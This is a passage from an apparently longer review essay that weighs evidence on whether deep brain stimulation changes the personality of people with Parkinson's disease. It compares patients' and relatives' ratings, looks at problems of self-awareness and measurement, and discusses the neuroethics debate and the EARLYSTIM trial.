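A change score contains the errors of two ratings, so its typical error is √2 times that of a single rating, or about 0.59 standard deviations. A drop of one standard deviation is about 1.7 times that error. If errors follow a normal distribution, about 4.4% of ratings would fall by at least that much even if the patients had not changed. The 49 patients each rated three characteristics, so we would expect between six and seven such drops among the 147 ratings. The patients reported five losses, so error alone could account for all of them.

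Merner and colleagues do not say which standard deviation they used, so the figures above are based on a guess that it was the spread of the patients' ratings before surgery. If it was the spread of the change scores, the reliability of the ratings does not affect the result, because noisier ratings would also have raised the threshold. In that case, if the changes followed a bell curve and the average had stayed the same, about 16% of them, or about 23 of the 147, would be losses that reached the threshold.

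The reliability of 0.828 is also for the average of a patient's three ratings, and a single rating is usually less reliable. With a reliability of 0.7, for instance, error would produce about 14 losses. On the other hand, six months is a long gap between tests for people with Parkinson's disease, and Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues explain that a long gap can make a measure look less reliable than it is, because the thing it measures may have changed.

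The five losses are no more than we would expect from random error under any of these assumptions. The number may be low because many patients' ratings really did go up, which would hide some of the accidental drops. But the 38 gains are too many for random error to explain under any of these assumptions.

The ratings could still reflect a shared bias. Patients gave their first ratings while ill enough to need surgery, and afterwards they and their relatives had good reason to hope it had worked. Merner and colleagues think wishful thinking is unlikely to have played a large part, because the later ratings came six and twelve months after surgery. But people can defend a big decision for much longer than a year. A comparison with patients still waiting for surgery would have been more convincing.

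Random error could account for the number of losses, but one or two of them may still have been real and serious. If all four losses were real, they affected 8% of the 49 patients, and with a sample of this size the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. A surgeon could tell a couple that most patients keep the qualities they value, but not that the risk is negligible.

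Comparing patients' ratings with their relatives' would be very useful here. If relatives' ratings contain as much error as patients' and the two sets of errors are unrelated, the chance that both would show an accidental loss in the same characteristic is about 0.2%, and we would expect fewer than one such match by chance in a study of this size. Two or three matching losses would therefore be good evidence that those patients had really changed. Merner and colleagues must have the data to count the matches, but they report only the totals.

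### Why the studies reach different conclusions

| Study | Ratings before surgery | What people rated | Time since surgery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Yes | Impulsiveness | 3 months | Relatives reported a larger rise in lack of premeditation, but the difference was not significant |
| Levy and colleagues | Yes | Apathy, disinhibition and executive functioning | About 16 months | Relatives reported a larger decline, but the tests are unclear |
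| Brezovar and colleagues | From memory | Problems common after brain damage | Often several years | Relatives reported more deterioration in two of five areas |
| Scharfenort and colleagues | From memory | Five broad traits | Typically 4 years | Both sides mostly reported the same declines, but differed on agreeableness |
| Mellace and colleagues | No | Amount of improvement | 6 months | Similar averages; limited agreement on individual patients |
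| Merner and colleagues | Yes | Three characteristics the patient valued | 6 and 12 months | Both sides mostly reported gains |

Memory errors may well have distorted the results from Ljubljana and Scandinavia, but they cannot fully explain why patients and relatives disagreed in some studies and not in others. In Tel Aviv, patients and relatives gave ratings both before and after surgery, and their ratings still differed. Mellace and colleagues relied on people's memory of how much the patient had improved, and found similar averages for the two groups.

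What people rated seems to matter more. Relatives reported more decline than patients mainly on scales about problems, such as apathy and poor planning. Patients and relatives gave similar answers when researchers asked about improvement or about qualities the patient valued. The same couple could give both results. For example, a husband and wife may agree that he has got his sense of humour back, as Merner and colleagues would have recorded, but still disagree, as Brezovar and colleagues would have recorded, about whether he can be trusted with the family's money.

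Timing may also play a part. The two studies with the most agreement followed patients for six months and a year. Follow-up was longer in Tel Aviv and often much longer in Ljubljana, so the disease had more time to affect patients' behaviour and perhaps their ability to notice it. Merner and colleagues based their count of individual losses on the six-month ratings alone, so it would not include apathy that developed later, after the doctors had reduced the drugs. But timing does not explain the Oslo results, which came from only three months after surgery.

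The choice of patients could also help explain the agreement in these two studies. The Cleveland team excluded people with dementia. The Milan team screened candidates for cognitive problems and psychiatric risk, and included only people who still had the device and came back for follow-up. Most hospitals screen candidates in some way, but this means the patients in both studies were likely to be good judges of themselves.

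Scharfenort and colleagues' results show that agreement is not always good news. When patient and relative report the same complaint, clinicians have less reason to doubt that something has changed, but they still have to find out why. Randomised trials would help with that, but Wilt and colleagues list the lack of them among the general weaknesses of this research, and the later studies have not remedied this.

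At their research sessions, the patients and relatives in Cleveland also completed the Iowa scales, the Frontal Systems Behavior Scale and a NEO inventory, but the 2024 article gives results only for the visual scales. The other results could answer part of the question fairly soon, by showing whether couples who agreed about humour and kindness also agreed about apathy, temper and judgement.

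## Why patients may miss a change and relatives may misjudge one

The Cleveland team's remaining ratings may show whether patients and relatives disagree about apathy, temper and judgement, but they will not show who is wrong. Researchers have usually suspected the patient, because brain disease can damage people's ability to observe themselves. Relatives can be wrong too, and many are exhausted, worried or angry when they fill in the form.

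### When a patient says that nothing has changed

In 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski described patients who did not know that the left side of their body was paralysed, a condition he called anosognosia. *Impaired Self-Awareness in Parkinson's and Huntington's Diseases* (Tondelli, Manigrasso and Zamboni, 2024) applies the word to anyone with a brain disorder who fails to recognise a deficit, or its severity, when clinicians and relatives can see it. The term suggests a total lack of awareness, but many patients notice some of their difficulties and underestimate the rest. According to *Neuropsychological correlates of reduced self-awareness of functional competency*, the newer term "impaired self-awareness" emerged to cover this partial unawareness.

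A man who has been shouting at his grandchildren since his operation may tell the neurologist that he is as patient as ever. If he has impaired self-awareness, he believes what he says, because the disease, or perhaps the stimulation, has weakened his ability to notice what he does.

He may instead be in denial, in the psychological sense. He can notice the shouting, and half does, but he cannot bear to think that he frightens the children, so he pushes the thought away. Clinicians sometimes look for distress or anger when they raise the subject, since a patient with impaired self-awareness is more likely to seem puzzled or indifferent. This is a rough guide at best, because anyone may get angry when accused of something he does not believe he did.

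A patient may also conceal a change he knows about, perhaps because he fears that the neurologist will turn down the stimulation and bring back his tremor. He might then answer differently on a confidential questionnaire than in an interview with his wife in the room. Some patients in Staubo and colleagues' study reported sexual behaviour that their relatives had not mentioned, so patients will sometimes tell a researcher more than their families know.

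The remaining possibility is a response shift, a change in the standards, priorities or meanings that a person uses to judge himself. Before surgery the man compared himself with his colleagues and rated his patience 6 out of 10. He has since joined a support group where several of the men are very short-tempered, and compared with them he still rates himself a 6. His wife still uses the old standard and lowers her rating from 6 to 4. He still notices his own behavior and could say accurately how often he shouted last week.

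Asking about the number of incidents is therefore a good way to detect a response shift. A researcher can also ask the patient to rate his earlier self again by his present standard. If he now rates himself 8 for the time before surgery, the two-point decline reappears, though recall bias may distort this second rating.

All four explanations could produce the same two-point gap on a questionnaire. Researchers often subtract the patient's score from the relative's and treat the result as a measure of awareness, assuming that the relative is right. Even if the relative is right, the scores cannot show whether a man does not know that he shouts or knows and will not admit it.

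### Frontotemporal dementia

That assumption is sometimes reasonable. Frontotemporal dementia is a group of diseases that destroy the front and sides of the brain. In the behavioural variant, people may lose their manners, their sympathy for others and their interest in almost everything. For *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2020), Saxon, Thompson and colleagues asked 15 patients with this variant and their relatives to complete the Frontal Systems Behavior Scale. The median increase in apathy since before the illness was 1 point according to the patients and 38 according to the relatives. The medians were 0 and 19 for disinhibition, and 8 and 41 for problems with planning and organising.

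Other evidence supports the relatives. In one test, people had to finish a sentence with an unrelated word, which meant suppressing the obvious one. The patients' median score for this was 1, compared with 7 for healthy volunteers. Most of the patients also had visible shrinkage of the frontal or temporal lobes. This evidence is not completely independent of the relatives' reports, because neurologists diagnose this dementia partly from what families tell them, but a relative's resentment could not cause the shrinkage.

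Patients with frontotemporal dementia who have poor insight seem to describe, fairly accurately, the personality they had before the illness. In *Self awareness and personality change in dementia* (Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2005), 12 patients with the disease described their current personality, while relatives described them both now and before the illness. Where the patients' insight was poor, their self-descriptions came closest to what relatives said about the past. *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease* reports the same pattern for empathy.

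DBS patients might also have an outdated picture of themselves. In Ljubljana, patients rated their present planning and social behaviour almost exactly as relatives rated the patients' behaviour before surgery. But we would expect the same result if the patients had not changed and their relatives were wrong about the present. The match supports an outdated self-image only if we already have reason to believe the relatives, as we do in frontotemporal dementia.

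The gaps after DBS are also far smaller. The Tel Aviv team used an earlier version of Saxon and colleagues' scale and found a gap for apathy of less than 4 points, compared with about 37 in frontotemporal dementia. The comparison is rough because the dementia patients had been ill for five years on average, while the Tel Aviv ratings were only about 19 months apart.

The average gap could be small even if a few cases were serious. If one patient in ten had a gap of 37 points and the other nine had none, the average would be 3.7, about what the Tel Aviv team found.

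### How well people with Parkinson's disease know themselves

Much of the research on awareness in Parkinson's disease concerns movement, which clinicians can observe directly. Tondelli and colleagues cite studies in which up to 66% of patients had reduced awareness of their movement symptoms. In one of these studies, a clinician rated patients without knowing how the patients had rated themselves.

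However, reduced awareness need not be a symptom of brain damage. *Parkinsonian Patients and Poor Awareness of Dyskinesias* cites a study in which 22 of 25 patients underestimated the involuntary movements their drugs caused. Another team had suggested that patients overlook these movements when they are mild and not disruptive. A third team found less awareness among people who had been ill for longer, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

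Maggi, Vitale and colleagues (2023), in *Unawareness of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, compared the answers of 67 patients in Naples with those of relatives who lived with them. On a scale from 0 to 72, patients rated their own apathy at 23.5 on average, while relatives rated it at 28.1. Agreement beyond chance on whether a patient was apathetic at all was low, at 0.25. Relatives reported more difficulty with planning and getting started than patients did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on emotional flatness.

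The Naples team also tested the patients' attention, flexibility and self-control. Patients who did worse tended to report less apathy in themselves than their relatives saw in them. This is better evidence of impaired self-awareness than the gap in ratings alone, because the tests did not depend on anyone's opinion of the patient. But the effect is not consistent, since earlier studies of apathy had found either substantial agreement between patients and relatives or that patients rated themselves as more apathetic than their relatives rated them.

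A recent German study seems at first to show that people with Parkinson's disease exaggerate their problems. Ye, Seidler and colleagues (2026), in *Executive anosognosia in progressive supranuclear palsy versus Parkinson’s disease*, compared 27 of them with 38 people who had progressive supranuclear palsy, a related disease that does more damage to the frontal lobes. The team subtracted a score for everyday complaints from a score on tests of word-finding and card-sorting:

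discrepancy = test performance − self-rated functioning

Both scores are in standard deviations from the average of all the patients. The Parkinson's patients scored 0.65 on the tests and −0.28 for their own view of their functioning, a discrepancy of about 0.9, which the team interprets as over-reporting. Their relatives' complaints gave a similar discrepancy, 0.8. But the average combines patients with two diseases, so these figures show only that complaints were high for people who did better than patients with a more damaging disease. The Parkinson's patients still did about one standard deviation worse than healthy people of their age on part of the card-sorting test, so they had a real difficulty to report.

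Ye and colleagues' other main finding, which does not have this problem, is that patients' complaints correlated strongly with depressive symptoms (about 0.65) but not with test performance. This matters after DBS because surgery can improve mood. Mosley and colleagues found that their Brisbane patients had fewer depressive symptoms after the operation. A patient who feels happier may report fewer failings even if he forgets and interrupts as often as before.

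Few researchers have directly tested self-awareness under STN stimulation. In *Subthalamic stimulation modulates self-estimation of patients with Parkinson's disease*, Florin, Mueller and colleagues (2013) had patients with and without stimulation do sums and choose how they wanted to be paid. One option was a tournament, which makes sense only for someone who expects to outperform others. More of the patients with stimulation chose it, including some whose results were in the bottom quarter. Florin and colleagues conclude that these patients had lost the correct standard for judging their own performance.

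That may be right, but someone might also enter a tournament because he enjoys competing or doesn't mind losing. Asking the patients to guess their rank would have distinguished between these explanations. The study also concerns arithmetic, and a patient who overestimates his ability at it may still know that he has been short with his wife.

### What can mislead a relative

Relatives' reports depend partly on how they are coping. Cavallieri and colleagues' review includes a German study of 25 relatives, more than half of whom described their wellbeing as negative a year after the patient's surgery. Those relatives were older, more anxious and more depressed than the rest. A depressed wife may notice every sharp remark and forget the kind ones, just as a depressed patient may exaggerate his failings.

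In *Predictors of Burden in Carers of Patients with Impulse Control Behaviors*, which studied relatives of 45 patients with such behaviours, the strain of caring correlated at 0.52 with the relative's own poor mental health and at 0.50 with the severity of the patient's psychiatric symptoms. Clinicians scored the symptoms by interviewing the relative, so strain could have made relatives describe worse symptoms. Worse symptoms could also have caused the strain.

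Mosley and colleagues' results suggest that patients' symptoms cause at least part of their relatives' strain. Relatives reported more strain when they considered the patient inattentive or lacking in empathy, which could reflect the relatives' own perception. But strain was also higher when patients rated themselves as more depressed, and when they made certain errors on the same kind of sentence-completion test that Saxon and colleagues used. A relative's exhaustion cannot easily affect either measure, so it would be a mistake to dismiss a complaint because the relative is under strain.

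The Brisbane couples also completed their questionnaires before surgery. Relatives who felt burdened then mostly still felt burdened six months after the operation, and those who had rated the patient as impulsive mostly still did. A researcher who met these relatives only after surgery could easily have attributed their complaints to the operation.

Relatives may also misjudge a change when roles at home shift. In a French study in the same review, 17 of 24 couples had marital conflicts after DBS. A woman who has run the household for ten years may feel pushed aside when her husband wants to handle the money again. He does contradict her more, but she may blame his character when the reason is that he can once more hold a pen and go to the bank. A clinician could ask whether he was like this before he became ill, and whether he has become domineering with people who never had to look after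 him.

Warnings may also shape what relatives see. If a surgeon tells a couple to look out for impulsiveness, the wife may see the first sign of it in an unplanned purchase that she would have ignored a year earlier. The warning may also help her recognise a real problem in time. Such warnings probably do not have an overwhelming influence, since the couples in another Brisbane study, who had all faced psychiatric effects of stimulation, felt unprepared despite the information they had received.

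Relatives have good reason to pay attention to trouble. They remember one evening of shouting better than thirty quiet ones, and a clinician who asks about problems will hear about the shouting. But when the Cleveland team asked about humour, kindness and other qualities that patients valued, relatives reported many more gains than losses.

Relatives can also miss or play down a decline. In Ye and colleagues' study, relatives of people with progressive supranuclear palsy reported fewer difficulties than the test results would suggest, though this comparison has the same weakness as the one for Parkinson's. Somebody who lives with a patient may get used to a slow change, or may take over the shopping and the bills, so that the patient's mistakes no longer show. Tolea and Galvin (2020), in *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status*, note that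 relatives who are asked about a patient's lifelong personality often describe the person they knew before the disease, which gives an outdated picture.

### How much healthy people disagree

Some disagreement is normal. Rankin and colleagues included 11 healthy older people, whose relatives rated them on the same eight traits. Ignoring direction, the differences between self-ratings and relatives' ratings totaled 68.6 points on average, or nearly 9 points per trait on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. For the patients with frontotemporal dementia, the difference was about 18 points per trait. So even in a disease known for loss of insight, disagreement about ordinary traits was only around twice the normal level.

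Relatives of the healthy volunteers also described what the volunteers had been like before retirement, or five years earlier if they had not retired. By the same calculation, the relatives reported changes of nearly 6 points per trait, though none of the volunteers had a brain disease or an operation. Eleven people are too few to set a standard, but researchers studying DBS should expect relatives to report at least some change regardless of the surgery's effect.

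Correlations show a similar pattern. *Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates* reports three correlations, ranging from 0.50 to 0.71, between healthy people's ratings of their own apathy and the ratings given by someone close to them. The middle value, 0.58, means that one person's ratings account for about a third of the variation in the other's. For patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, the correlations were between 0.17 and 0.25.

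The Cleveland patients' reports of change correlated with their relatives' reports at 0.30 to 0.66. Two people usually agree less about how someone has changed than about what that person is like now, so these pairs agreed about as well as healthy people do.

### Which traits each witness knows better

In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed the self–other knowledge asymmetry model, which predicts whether people or their friends will judge a trait more accurately. People should be the best judges of their own traits that are hard to observe from outside, such as anxiety. Their friends should be better at judging traits such as intelligence or rudeness, which are so desirable or undesirable that people find it hard to be objective about themselves. Both should do about equally well with traits that are easy to see and fairly neutral, such as talkativeness.

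To test this, Vazire had 165 people rate themselves, had friends and strangers rate them too, and compared the ratings with how the 165 performed on a series of tests. People best judged their own anxiety and related traits, their friends best judged their intellect, and all three groups judged extraversion about equally well.

In an account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire explains that some people overestimated their intelligence and looks while others underestimated them, so self-ratings bore almost no relation to reality. Close friends were often more generous than the people themselves, but they still rated the more intelligent people higher. In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire attributes such errors to motives that can distort a self-image in either direction. A patient may therefore judge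 his own temper too harshly.

In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl had earlier compared self-ratings and ratings by others with recordings of people's daily lives. Vazire concludes that, overall, people know themselves about as well as others know them. Later recordings of everyday behaviour have only partly supported the model, and neither kind of rating predicted behaviour very accurately.

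For DBS, the model predicts that relatives will be better at recognising rashness and rudeness, and patients at recognising their own distress. Most of the studies of Parkinson's patients had nothing to check the ratings against, so they cannot show who was accurate. But if the model is right, patients and relatives should at least disagree most about undesirable behaviour that others can see.

| Characteristic | Better judge, according to the model | What patients and relatives reported |
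|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and distress | Patient | No significant difference (Brezovar and colleagues) |
| Sociability | Both about equally | Nearly the same number reported a decline (Scharfenort and colleagues) |
| Lack of consideration | Relative | Relatives were less favourable (Brezovar and colleagues; Scharfenort and colleagues) |
| Rashness and poor planning | Relative | Relatives reported more deterioration (Brezovar and colleagues); no significant difference (Pham and colleagues) |
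| Irritability | Relative | No significant difference (Brezovar and colleagues) |
| Private sexual behaviour | Patient | Patients reported cases that relatives did not (Staubo and colleagues) |

The fit is reasonable but not close. Irritability is the clearest exception, because it is both unwelcome and easy to see. The results for sexual behaviour show that where a behaviour happens also matters. A relative may judge rudeness at dinner very well but know nothing about what the patient does online at night.

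Another reason not to apply the model mechanically is that Vazire tested whether raters could tell which people were more anxious or more intelligent than others, not whether they could notice that one person had changed over a year. Someone could be good at one task and poor at the other. The friends in the study also had much less at stake than a wife who has to live with the patient, though she also knows more. In a 2010 reply to comments for the National Humanities Center, Vazire suggests that very close companions are probably the best judges of traits that are hidden and unflattering, such as insecurity.

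Brain stimulation may also weaken a patient's advantage over others in judging his own feelings. This apparently happened to Coutinho and colleagues' patient, who could not stop laughing but denied feeling euphoric.

### Whether a clinician is a third witness

The neurologist's agreement with the wife adds little evidence against the patient's account if the neurologist got her view from the wife.

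Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have changed, and that relatives report a change in 60% of the patients who changed and 20% of those who did not. The relatives will report 12 real changes and 16 false ones, so their reports of change will be correct 43% of the time. Now suppose that a neurologist is just as accurate and assesses the patients without hearing from the family. She will agree with the relatives in about 7 of the 12 real cases and 3 of the 16 false ones, and when both report a change, they will be right 69% of the time. If she only repeats what the relatives told her, they will still be right 43% of the time.

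Most clinicians are somewhere in between. In Brisbane, a psychiatrist interviewed patients after the patient, the relative or a clinician raised concern about "out of character" behaviour. The psychiatrist could see for himself whether a patient talked too fast or seemed unusually elated. But he knew about the concern, which may have affected what he asked and how he interpreted the answers. For lapses that happen only at home, such as a night-time shopping spree, he would have depended almost entirely on what the couple told him.

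A clinic could make its judgement more independent with little effort. One clinician could interview and rate the patient before anyone speaks to the family, or rate the patient from a video of the appointment without knowing who had complained. This would work well for restlessness, inappropriate jokes or a flat expression, but not for gambling.

### What could break a tie

Computer tasks do not rely on anyone's opinion, but "impulsive" covers several kinds of behaviour, and stimulation affects them differently. Pote, Torkamani and colleagues (2016), in *Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces impulsive action*, found that patients acted impulsively with the stimulator on when they were under pressure to respond quickly. *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus* reports that briefly stimulating the right subthalamic nucleus made 15 people take fewer risks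 in a card game. Torta, Vizzari and colleagues (2012), in *Impulsivities and Parkinson's Disease*, tested 21 patients with the stimulator on and off and found that stimulation did not make them less willing to wait.

A clinician therefore has to choose a test that matches the complaint. A test of how well a man can hold back a response is a very poor measure of whether he gives money to strangers, so the clinician should not treat a good score as evidence against his wife's report that he does.

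Even a suitable task may not reflect daily life. According to *Cognitive and Behavioral Inhibition Deficits in Parkinson’s Disease*, earlier studies consistently found no significant relationship between patients' test results and questionnaires about the same abilities. Poor self-awareness could explain this, but so could the test setting, a quiet room with a researcher giving instructions. A patient may hold back there and still interrupt everyone at a noisy family lunch. Poor results, especially if worse than before surgery, are therefore stronger evidence for the relative's account than good results are for the patient's.

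Asking several people who know the patient would also help, provided they have formed their own views. Vazire used several friends for each person, which reduces the influence of any one friend's mistakes. Two daughters who hear about their father from their mother would add little, because they would share her mistakes. A colleague or an old friend who never had to care for the patient may be more useful, even if they see the patient less often. The clinician should ask each person separately, and about specific events.

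Patients and relatives can compare their accounts more easily if they wrote them down beforehand. In *Staying "True to You" with Deep Brain Stimulation*, Hurley (2024) proposes that the patient and a relative each write down, before surgery, how they see the patient's personality and identity. If the relative later thinks the patient has changed, they can both go back to what they wrote. The record cannot show who is right about the patient now, but it would prevent an argument about how each of them saw him before surgery. A patient who dismisses his relative's memory might also accept what he wrote himself.

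The best way to test the patient's and the relative's accounts would be to change the stimulation without telling anyone which setting is in use. Mosley and colleagues used a simpler version. When the psychiatrist found new symptoms, the neurologist reduced the current or moved it to another contact. If the symptoms quickly disappeared or greatly improved, the team attributed them to the stimulation. They do not report hiding the change from the patient, the relative or the psychiatrist, any of whom might have seen an improvement because they expected one.

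In a blinded version, a technician would alternate between the usual setting and another that controls the tremor about equally well. After each pair of periods, perhaps several days each, the patient and his wife would separately say in which one he had been more irritable. Over six pairs, someone who could not tell the settings apart would have only about a 1 in 32 chance of picking the same one every time. If his wife did so and he chose inconsistently, she would have detected something that he had not. The reverse could also happen, for instance if he felt a restlessness that he never showed.

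The method has limits. If the tremor returns on the second setting, everyone will know which setting is on. Some effects may take longer than a few days to appear or fade. Even if neither partner can tell the settings apart, the wife may be right that her husband has changed, because the test would not detect a change caused by the disease or a lower dose of his drugs. The clinician must also be able to stop the test at once if the patient becomes manic or depressed.

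## Did neuroethics overstate the evidence?

Philosophers and ethicists wrote about what DBS might do to a person's character before tests of this kind had been done. Articles on DBS and personality in neuroethics, the field that deals with moral questions arising from brain science, multiplied from about 2009. In 2018 Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen called this literature a bubble, inflated well beyond the evidence. They were right about much of it, though their own counting has some of the faults they criticized.

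### The electric doll

*Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2006), a widely discussed study, assessed 29 French patients with Parkinson's disease before STN surgery and again 18 to 24 months afterwards, using standard scales and long unstructured interviews. The operation had worked by the usual measures, with much better movement, higher quality of life and no significant decline in thinking. But the patients' social adjustment, meaning how they got on at work, at home and with other people, did not improve. As mentioned earlier, 17 of 24 couples had marital conflicts. Only nine of the 16 patients who had worked before the operation went back to work.

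The team thought that patients and families were struggling to cope with a sudden change in their lives, and recommended psychological and social support before and after surgery. They did not conclude that electrodes had altered anyone's character. *Neurosurgery in Parkinson's disease* (Agid, Schüpbach and colleagues, 2006), a second paper on the same patients, gave similar advice. Neither paper had a comparison group, so it is hard to say how many of the couples would have quarrelled anyway. The flat scores for social adjustment are also ambiguous, because patients without surgery might have got worse over the same two years.

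In the interviews, patients said that they felt "like a robot" or "like an electric doll". The philosopher Françoise Baylis later quoted the doll remark to support the idea that DBS can threaten agency, a person's capacity to act on her own decisions. In *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, a reply to their critics, Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2020) object to this use of the remark because the French team had treated such remarks as signs of an altered body image. The team had suggested that these patients found it hard to accept the implanted material. Anke Snoek, Sanneke de Haan and two co-authors answered that body and agency are not separate, so a disturbed body image can itself threaten agency.

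A patient who calls herself an electric doll might mean that she has a battery in her chest, or that something other than her own will is moving her. As Gilbert and colleagues say, one would have to read the whole interview or talk to her again to find out. The same caution applies to the French team's body-image classification, which is also an interpretation.

### From 1,535 articles to eight

The 2018 article used the abbreviation PIAAAS for personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy and self. Its argument runs as follows:

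1. A literature search found 1,535 articles, of which only 64 reported first-hand research on patients.
2. Of those 64, 43 did not support a direct link between DBS and changes in PIAAAS.
3. Another 13 offered marginal evidence or single cases.
4. The remaining eight covered 168 patients, and none had a control group.
5. Theoretical articles had meanwhile multiplied, and many of them suggested such a link without good evidence or took the evidence out of context.
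6. The debate was therefore a bubble, and it might frighten patients away from a useful treatment.

The evidence was even thinner than a count of eight papers implies, because they cover only six separate groups of patients. The two French papers, for example, describe the same people. The eight also include the studies by Pham and colleagues and by Lewis and colleagues, in which relatives' reports differed from patients' for reasons that remain unclear.

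Some of the eight do not attribute the changes to stimulation either. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, note that both French papers favoured indirect explanations. Patients may have struggled to readjust to ordinary life, or their movement problems may have masked psychiatric symptoms they already had. A philosopher who cited these papers as evidence that the current itself alters personality claimed more than the researchers did, so the charge of overstatement is fair on this point.

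### Separating stimulation from its rivals

To show that stimulation changed a patient, researchers have to rule out the other causes described earlier (lower drug doses, advancing disease and new roles at home), as well as brain injury from the operation. Comparing DBS patients with similar patients on drugs alone rules out some of these causes, and turning the stimulator off rules out others.

| Possible cause | Would similar patients on drugs alone show the change? | Would it disappear with the stimulator off? |
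|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | No | Usually, though perhaps slowly |
| Injury during the operation | No | No |
| Lower doses of dopamine drugs | No | No |
| Progress of the disease | Yes | No |
| New roles at home and at work | Mostly not | Not within hours or days |

A drug-treated control group therefore controls mainly for the effects of the disease. To isolate the effects of the operation, a surgeon would have to implant electrodes in everyone and leave some stimulators off for the first few months. Doctors could isolate the effects of the drugs only by keeping doses the same in both groups, which is difficult when one group no longer needs them.

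A later trial, known as EARLYSTIM, shows what a control group can add. Schuepbach, Rau and colleagues (2013), in *Neurostimulation for Parkinson’s Disease with Early Motor Complications*, randomly assigned 251 patients in France and Germany to DBS with drugs or to drugs alone, and followed them for two years. The trial did not test personality as such, but it did record psychiatric problems. These are the numbers of patients affected; "serious" mostly means that the problem led to a hospital stay, disability or death:

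| Problem | DBS with drugs (124 patients) | Drugs alone (127 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or hallucinations, serious | 0 | 6 |
| Impulse control disorder, serious | 1 | 5 |
| Depression, serious | 6 | 1 |
| Impulse control disorder, moderate or severe but not classed as serious | 18 | 15 |
| Depression, moderate or severe but not classed as serious | 21 | 23 |

The control group had about as many cases of impulse control disorder as the stimulated group, which had about 19. Anyone who saw only the stimulated patients might have blamed the electrodes for all of them. Some kinds of serious case were more common with stimulation and others were more common in the control group, but the numbers are small. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for serious psychosis, 0.06 for serious depression and 0.21 for serious impulse control disorders, so only the difference in psychosis is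 reasonably clear. Average mood scores improved more with stimulation, even though more of the stimulated patients had serious depression.

*Behavioural outcomes of subthalamic stimulation and medical therapy versus medical therapy alone* (Lhommée, Wojtecki and colleagues, 2018) reported more detailed ratings from the same trial. The score for behaviours associated with too much dopamine, such as impulse control disorders, fell by 1.26 points in the DBS group and rose by 1.12 in the control group. Doctors started antipsychotics in nine control patients and one DBS patient. Changes in apathy and depression scores did not differ between the groups.

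On these measures the unstimulated patients fared worse, probably because of their medication. Their average drug dose rose by 21% over the two years, while the DBS group's fell by 39%. The trial therefore compares two whole treatments, which is useful to a couple deciding about surgery but doesn't isolate the effect of stimulation. Everyone also knew who had a stimulator, which may have biased the behavioural ratings. The patients were all 60 or younger, and none had dementia or acute psychosis.

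Patients' social lives also went better in EARLYSTIM than in the earlier French study, though the two used different scales. Scores for psychosocial problems improved by 2.5 points out of 33 with stimulation and by 0.4 without it. The EARLYSTIM patients had been ill for only seven and a half years on average, so they may have had less of their working and married lives to rebuild.

Pugh and colleagues discuss a control-group result like this as if it came from the 2006 study and from patients who received sham stimulation. The 2006 study had no control group, and the EARLYSTIM controls had no electrodes, so neither study can show how much of a reported change is a placebo effect.

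### What switching the stimulator can settle

Each patient can also serve as his own control, with the stimulator on and then off. Pugh and colleagues consider three possible results. If a patient's character changes under stimulation without any improvement in his symptoms, and the change disappears when the device is off, stimulation is probably the direct cause. If his symptoms improve and his character stays the same, symptom relief does not necessarily change character. In the third case, which they think is common, symptom relief and the character change appear and disappear together. Stimulation might then have changed him directly, or he might be behaving differently because he feels well.

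They say the third case would require a control group whose symptoms had improved just as much without DBS. Such patients are hard to find, because most people have DBS after other treatments have failed. Surgeons can destroy a small piece of tissue instead, but Pugh and colleagues think it would be wrong to assign patients to an irreversible operation to answer this question. The patients with levodopa pumps in Scharfenort and colleagues' study are a rough substitute, though nobody matched them for improvement.

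This is a little too pessimistic. If a man's recklessness stops ten minutes after a technician turns the device off, his new role in the marriage cannot explain the recklessness, because that role has not changed. Newer electrodes also let clinicians steer the current. If a different setting controls the tremor equally well and the recklessness goes away, relief from tremor did not cause it.

In their 2020 reply, Gilbert and colleagues raise the opposite difficulty, that a change that persists with the device off could still be due to DBS. Stimulation may alter connections between nerve cells over months, in ways that would outlast the current. They also mention a 2017 study that attributed personality changes to the reduction in dopamine drugs, which switching off the stimulator would not reverse either.

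However, their definition of a cause is mistaken. They say a necessary cause is present whenever the effect occurs, and a sufficient cause produces the effect every time. If DBS is neither, they write, it merely accompanies the change. By that rule, smoking would not cause lung cancer, since some non-smokers get it and most smokers do not. Dopamine drugs can also produce impulsive behaviour, so DBS is clearly not necessary for it, and most DBS patients never become manic. But Coutinho and colleagues had good evidence that certain settings caused their patient's uncontrollable laughter, because it returned when they restored those settings.

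Such evidence is easiest to get for changes that come and go quickly, which clinicians are least willing to call personality changes. In interviews that Gilbert and other colleagues published in 2017, one patient recalled not being "me" on a day when the clinic had turned the stimulation up. The patient knew the cause and knew that the clinic could fix it. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* classes this as a side effect because it did not last. A slow change over two years would fit the definition of personality much better, but by then the patient's drugs, disease and marriage could also have contributed.

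Pugh and colleagues doubt that the causal question matters much. If a patient has become a stranger to his wife, they argue, that deserves moral attention whether the stimulation caused it directly or his recovery did. The cause would matter more if there were an equally good treatment without this effect, but usually there is not. But the clinic still has to choose between changing the electrode contact, raising the drug dose and referring the couple to a counsellor, and a wrong guess about the cause leads to the wrong choice. Gilbert and colleagues also point out that the cause affects what clinicians should tell candidates for surgery.

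Pugh and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that DBS differs from tablets in how patients decide whether to continue. A tablet wears off, so a patient regularly finds out what he is like with less of the drug, and he has to decide to take the next one. DBS runs continuously, so a patient normally decides whether to continue while under stimulation. If the stimulation has changed what he wants, it may also have changed whether he wants to keep receiving it.

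### Silence is weak evidence

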